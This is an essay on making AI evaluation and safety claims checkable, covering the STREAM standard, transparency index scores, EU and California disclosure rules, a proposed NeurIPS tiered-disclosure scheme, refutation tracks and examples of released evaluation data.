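STREAM, a standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It lists what a company's model report should contain: the threat the test relates to, the number of questions and how they were graded, the version tested and whether its safeguards were on, the uncertainty in the score, and how human experts did. The report should also state what result would have changed the company's conclusion. This is valuable because a company that can't name such a result would have declared the model safe whatever the score.

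A report that followed STREAM would have exposed the 120 refusals in the earlier biology example. But STREAM is a standard for describing evaluations, so a company can satisfy it without releasing item-level results, and readers would still have to trust the company's account. If a company ignores STREAM, outsiders can only point this out.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average in 2025 was 40, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for disclosing information about their models, and none adequately reported how much their training data overlapped with the tests.

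The average was 58 in 2024, though part of the drop may reflect new questions and newly added companies. The Index also covers much besides evaluation, such as training data and how people use the models, so a score of 40 doesn't mean outsiders can check 40% of a company's results. The range of scores is more informative than the average, with IBM at 95 in 2025 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. A commercial company can evidently disclose most of what the Index covers, although IBM's models compete less directly with the strongest ones, so it may have less to lose.

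### What European and Californian law make public

Two laws apply to the largest AI developers whether or not they want to publish research. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and companies can show that they meet these duties by signing and following a voluntary code of practice. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and is strictest for companies with annual revenue over $500 million.

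| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company publishes | Where needed to assess or reduce serious risks, summaries of its safety framework and of its report on each model | Its safety framework, and a report on each new model summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results |
| What goes only to officials | The full model report, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test | Summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and reports of serious safety incidents |
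| What it may cut from the public version | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets | Trade secrets and details that bear on security or public safety, if it explains the cuts and keeps the full version for five years |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act itself | $1 million per violation |

Neither requires a company to publish item-level results. European officials see some raw data, but five samples can easily miss grading errors. If 10% of a test's grades were wrong, five random samples would include a wrong one only 41% of the time, while sixty would include one more than 99% of the time. The EU's AI Office can ask for more than five samples, which would make such errors easier to catch.

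SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for honest and reasonable mistakes. This gives readers a little more reason to trust a published safety result about such risks, since inventing one is now illegal. The rule doesn't cover a result such as a 72% score on 500 questions about contract law or algebra.

### The 2026 proposal for safety claims at NeurIPS

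Vishwarupe and colleagues at the University of Oxford want NeurIPS to demand more of papers that make safety claims. They describe an "evidential inversion", in which the claims with the largest consequences are the hardest to reproduce. They rate reproducibility as moderate for ordinary capability benchmarks and near zero for a company's conclusions about large-scale risk. These ratings are judgments, not measurements, but they are consistent with what companies release.

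Vishwarupe and colleagues chose Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, as their example because they considered its disclosure the most cooperative available. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute and others tested the model. Outsiders still couldn't reproduce the safety findings, because Anthropic had redacted important passages and relied heavily on internal methods.

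The proposal covers claims that a highly capable general-purpose model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. It doesn't cover a score by itself, so the 72% would count only if the paper used it to justify releasing the model. But the proposal does cover any paper that reports a test of certain dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction or carrying out cyberattacks without human help, whatever the paper concludes and however small the model. Otherwise authors could avoid the rule by drawing no conclusion.

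Authors would list each safety claim in a *claim inventory*, along with the material needed to evaluate it, how much of that material they will disclose, and what remains uncertain. A scope statement would specify which version of the model they tested, whether they tested it offline or in real use, and which parts of the surrounding system, such as monitoring, were present. Authors would also have to choose one of three disclosure tiers.

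| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release creates no serious added risk | Prompts, code, grading rules, data or a substitute, and the model version | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | Public release is risky, but confidential review is possible | Everything to a confidential panel, and a summary to the public | Strong conclusions, with stated limits |
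| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only |

The last column contains the proposal's best idea, which Vishwarupe and colleagues call right-scaling. Authors may keep everything secret, but they may then claim only what others can review. A team in the restricted tier could mention that it had seen no incidents in 90 days of use, but it could not conclude that the model was below a danger threshold. A paper whose main result depended on such a claim would not be suitable for NeurIPS as an empirical safety paper.

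Reviewers could challenge the choice of tier. For the controlled tier, NeurIPS would set up a panel of five to seven people serving three-year terms. Panel members would recuse themselves from any paper by someone they had written with in the past five years. They would work on a secure system belonging to a host, such as a national AI safety institute, and would not make local copies. The host, but not the panel, would know who the authors were. The panel would then publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence was adequate.

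In the first year, NeurIPS would add only the inventory and five questions to its checklist. The panel would follow as a trial with at most five papers a cycle. Accepted papers would later be labelled as publicly reproducible, confidentially reviewed or restricted claim. Authors would have to revise a poor justification for secrecy. Refusing to change tier would lead to a downgraded claim, and requesting confidential review in bad faith would lead to rejection of the paper.

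In a hypothetical case, a team claims that its model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 private prompts. The team gives the panel the prompts, the score for each one, the instructions for the model that graded the answers, the reasoning behind the threshold, and access to the exact model version tested. The panel finds the claim adequately supported but notes that the grading model disagreed with human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample.

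At that rate, about 190 of the 2,400 grades would be in dispute. These could change the verdict if the model scored close to the threshold, but the sample public summary gives neither the score nor the threshold. The panel could publish both numbers without helping anyone build a weapon, and readers would then have to take less on trust.

### Objections and replies

Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections.

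| Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Some safety evidence is too dangerous to release | Only the public tier requires release, and experts already review secret material in medicine and computer security |
| Labs can influence governments without NeurIPS | Labs still seek peer review because it gives their work a legitimacy that company reports lack |
| Stricter rules would drive companies away | Companies already combine public reports with confidential review, and a claim that can't pass even confidential review has told readers something |
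| Models behave differently in real use, so reproducing a test proves little | The scope statement limits the claim to the conditions tested |
| Companies could capture the panel, or secrets could leak | Fixed terms, conflict rules and access logs reduce both risks |

The reply about dangerous material succeeds because right-scaling is consistent with secrecy being fully justified and with readers still lacking evidence. The reply about real use also succeeds, because the objection applies to every laboratory test, and reproducing a result at least establishes what happened in the test.

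The reply on whether labs need NeurIPS is weak. Labs do publish research there, but they use system cards and risk reports to announce that a new model is safe, as with Mythos Preview, the proposal's main example. The rule would cover the research behind such announcements but miss most of the announcements themselves. It could still help if governments or journalists began to ask why a company's report had no comparable label.

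Vishwarupe and colleagues are right that NeurIPS would lose little if a lab took an uncheckable claim elsewhere, but the lab's absence would reveal less than they suppose. The lab may only want to avoid delay or legal work, and refusals to share data have turned out to be weak evidence of bad results.

A serious worry is that the labs could still capture the panel, because few people can judge a test of biological weapons knowledge and many of them have worked with the labs. The proposal is also inconsistent about who may serve. The main text limits the panel to unaffiliated academics and staff of national institutes, but an appendix also allows evaluators such as METR, as well as company researchers who advise without voting. Leaks are another risk, since access logs can help trace them but can't undo them.

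Time may be a larger problem than either. The whole panel has 40 to 60 hours per paper, or 6 to 12 hours per member. That is enough to study the method and a sample of the records, but not to check 2,400 answers.

The inventory and right-scaling are the most valuable parts, and NeurIPS could adopt them now at almost no cost. They need no secure computers, and any journal, company or reader could also apply them.

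### Publishing refutations

Releasing records does little good if nobody examines them, and researchers get little credit for finding other people's mistakes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Position* that machine-learning conferences open a "Refutations and Critiques" track so that such work earns more credit.

Journals have established ways to publish comments and corrections, but the large machine-learning conferences mostly don't. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a data-privacy paper that won an award at a leading conference in 2022. Other researchers showed that its method protected privacy no better than a naive alternative, and that one of its proofs assumed something stronger than the result it was meant to prove. In another case, a researcher found that a new training method had beaten an older one only because the older one was badly tuned. He reported this on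 Twitter but never wrote it up, because he thought the field wouldn't value such a paper.

They also argue that nothing can compel authors to withdraw a flawed paper after acceptance. That is a little too strong today, because NeurIPS reserves the right to revoke a paper's publication if an investigation finds a breach of its code of conduct. An honest mistake in an analysis would probably not be a breach, and the track is mostly for such mistakes.

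Submissions would need verifiable evidence against a central claim of an influential paper, and reviewers would reject quibbles and personal attacks. The criticised authors would take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. The link is especially important because one published critique of a well-known paper has received 2% as many citations as its target, so most people who read the original probably never see the reply.

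Refutations can be wrong too, so Schaeffer and colleagues propose reviewing them rigorously, possibly in several rounds. They mention critics who reported that a defence against manipulated images did not work, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. But Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that conferences lack the reviewers to catch flaws in ordinary papers, with 27,000 submissions to NeurIPS in 2025, and it isn't clear why review would work better for refutations. Released data would be a better safeguard, because a third group could then work out which side had made the mistake. Even the sample refutation that accompanied the proposal depended on the original paper's code.

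NeurIPS announced in *MLRC 2026* that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 as a community experiment, would be an official track at its December 2026 conference and would welcome careful failures to reproduce a result as much as confirmations. Under the *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, a study must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* and must concern papers that appeared in leading machine-learning conferences or journals since 2025. A failed attempt to reproduce a score from a company's launch post would therefore not clearly qualify.

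### Good release in practice

Some groups already publish far more than any rule requires, and others have used their files to find errors and answer new questions.

The maintainers of SWE-bench ask teams on its leaderboard to submit the repairs their models wrote, along with logs. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote extra tests for those repairs and, without rerunning any models, found 345 that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successful. Correcting the grades affected 24.4% of the entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Similarly, Yang, Qin and colleagues used Kapoor and colleagues' agent logs to look for leaked answers in runs that someone else had paid for.

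METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It publishes the result of each run, with the model, the task and an estimate of how long the task takes a person, while keeping many of the tasks private. Toby Ord used METR's results in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) to test a simple idea, that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. If so, its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is

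P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is its time horizon. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is then 0.32 × *h*, or about 19 minutes for a model with a one-hour horizon. Ord found that the formula fitted reasonably well. A published horizon alone could not have tested it, because that requires success rates at many task lengths.

Epoch AI lets anyone download its benchmark results, and it also publishes the logs for many of the tests it runs itself. Ivanov, for example, used its index to compare perplexity with capability. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used item-level results from public leaderboards to work out which questions best predict a model's overall score. They found that about 100 well-chosen questions are enough to estimate performance on the 14,000 questions of MMLU to within about two points. Researchers with small budgets can now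 run a cheaper test because others had published results for each question as well as averages.

Released evaluation data are much easier to reuse when the files share a format. Inspect, free evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, saves the settings, messages and grades of a run in one standard log. *Every Eval Ever* proposes a format for combining results from different harnesses. NeurIPS already requires datasets to have a machine-readable description in a format called Croissant. Without something similar for results, anyone comparing grades from ten labs would first have to work out how each lab records a refusal.

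### A minimum package for the 72%

A lab that wanted others to believe its score of 72% on 500 questions could release the records listed in the table. The sensitive version is for tests on subjects such as dangerous biology. It follows the controlled tier but gives the public more numbers than the invented case above.

| Record | Open version | Sensitive version: public | Sensitive version: reviewer only |
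|---|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | Snapshot, prompts, tools, attempts per question and harness | Snapshot, attempts per question, and whether safeguards were on | Full prompts, harness and access to the snapshot |
| Grades | One row per question, with the rival model's grade beside it | The same rows, shuffled and without descriptions | Rows matched to the questions |
| Questions and answers | All 500, or 50 drawn by public lottery if the test is still in use | A hash of the full file | All 500, with their sources |
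| Transcripts | All those for the published questions | Numbers of refusals, crashes and time-outs | All 500 |
| Check on the grading | A sample graded by people, and how often they agreed with the harness | The size of the sample and the rate of agreement | The sample itself |
| Other runs | Every run and variant tried on these questions, with its score and the reason for dropping it | The same | Logs of the dropped runs |
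| Training data | The number of test questions found in it, and the rule for counting a match | The same | The matches |

The lab should shuffle whole rows, keeping the two models' grades for each question together, so readers can still count the questions that only one model got right.

The package is small. The grades take up a few kilobytes, and the 500 transcripts take up roughly 4 megabytes if each answer runs to 2,000 tokens. Most of the work is keeping a record of the dropped runs, which is easy if the lab starts before the first run and almost impossible afterwards. Outsiders can't confirm that this record is complete, but hiding another 20 variants is much riskier for a lab that has stated in writing that it tried three than for a lab that never gave a number.

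For the sensitive version, one reviewer could read all 500 transcripts in about 42 hours, at five minutes each. Reading a random 50 would take about four hours, but even if the reviewer found no wrong grades among them, as many as 27 of the 500 could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. If all 27 errors favoured the model, its true score would be 66.6%.

A lab's claim should match what it released. If it released the data openly, it can write that its model scored 72% and invite anyone to check. If it shared sensitive records only with a named reviewer, it can report the score, add that the reviewer examined the records, and say how many transcripts that person read. If it did neither, it can say only that the model scored 72% in an internal test that nobody outside the company has reviewed.
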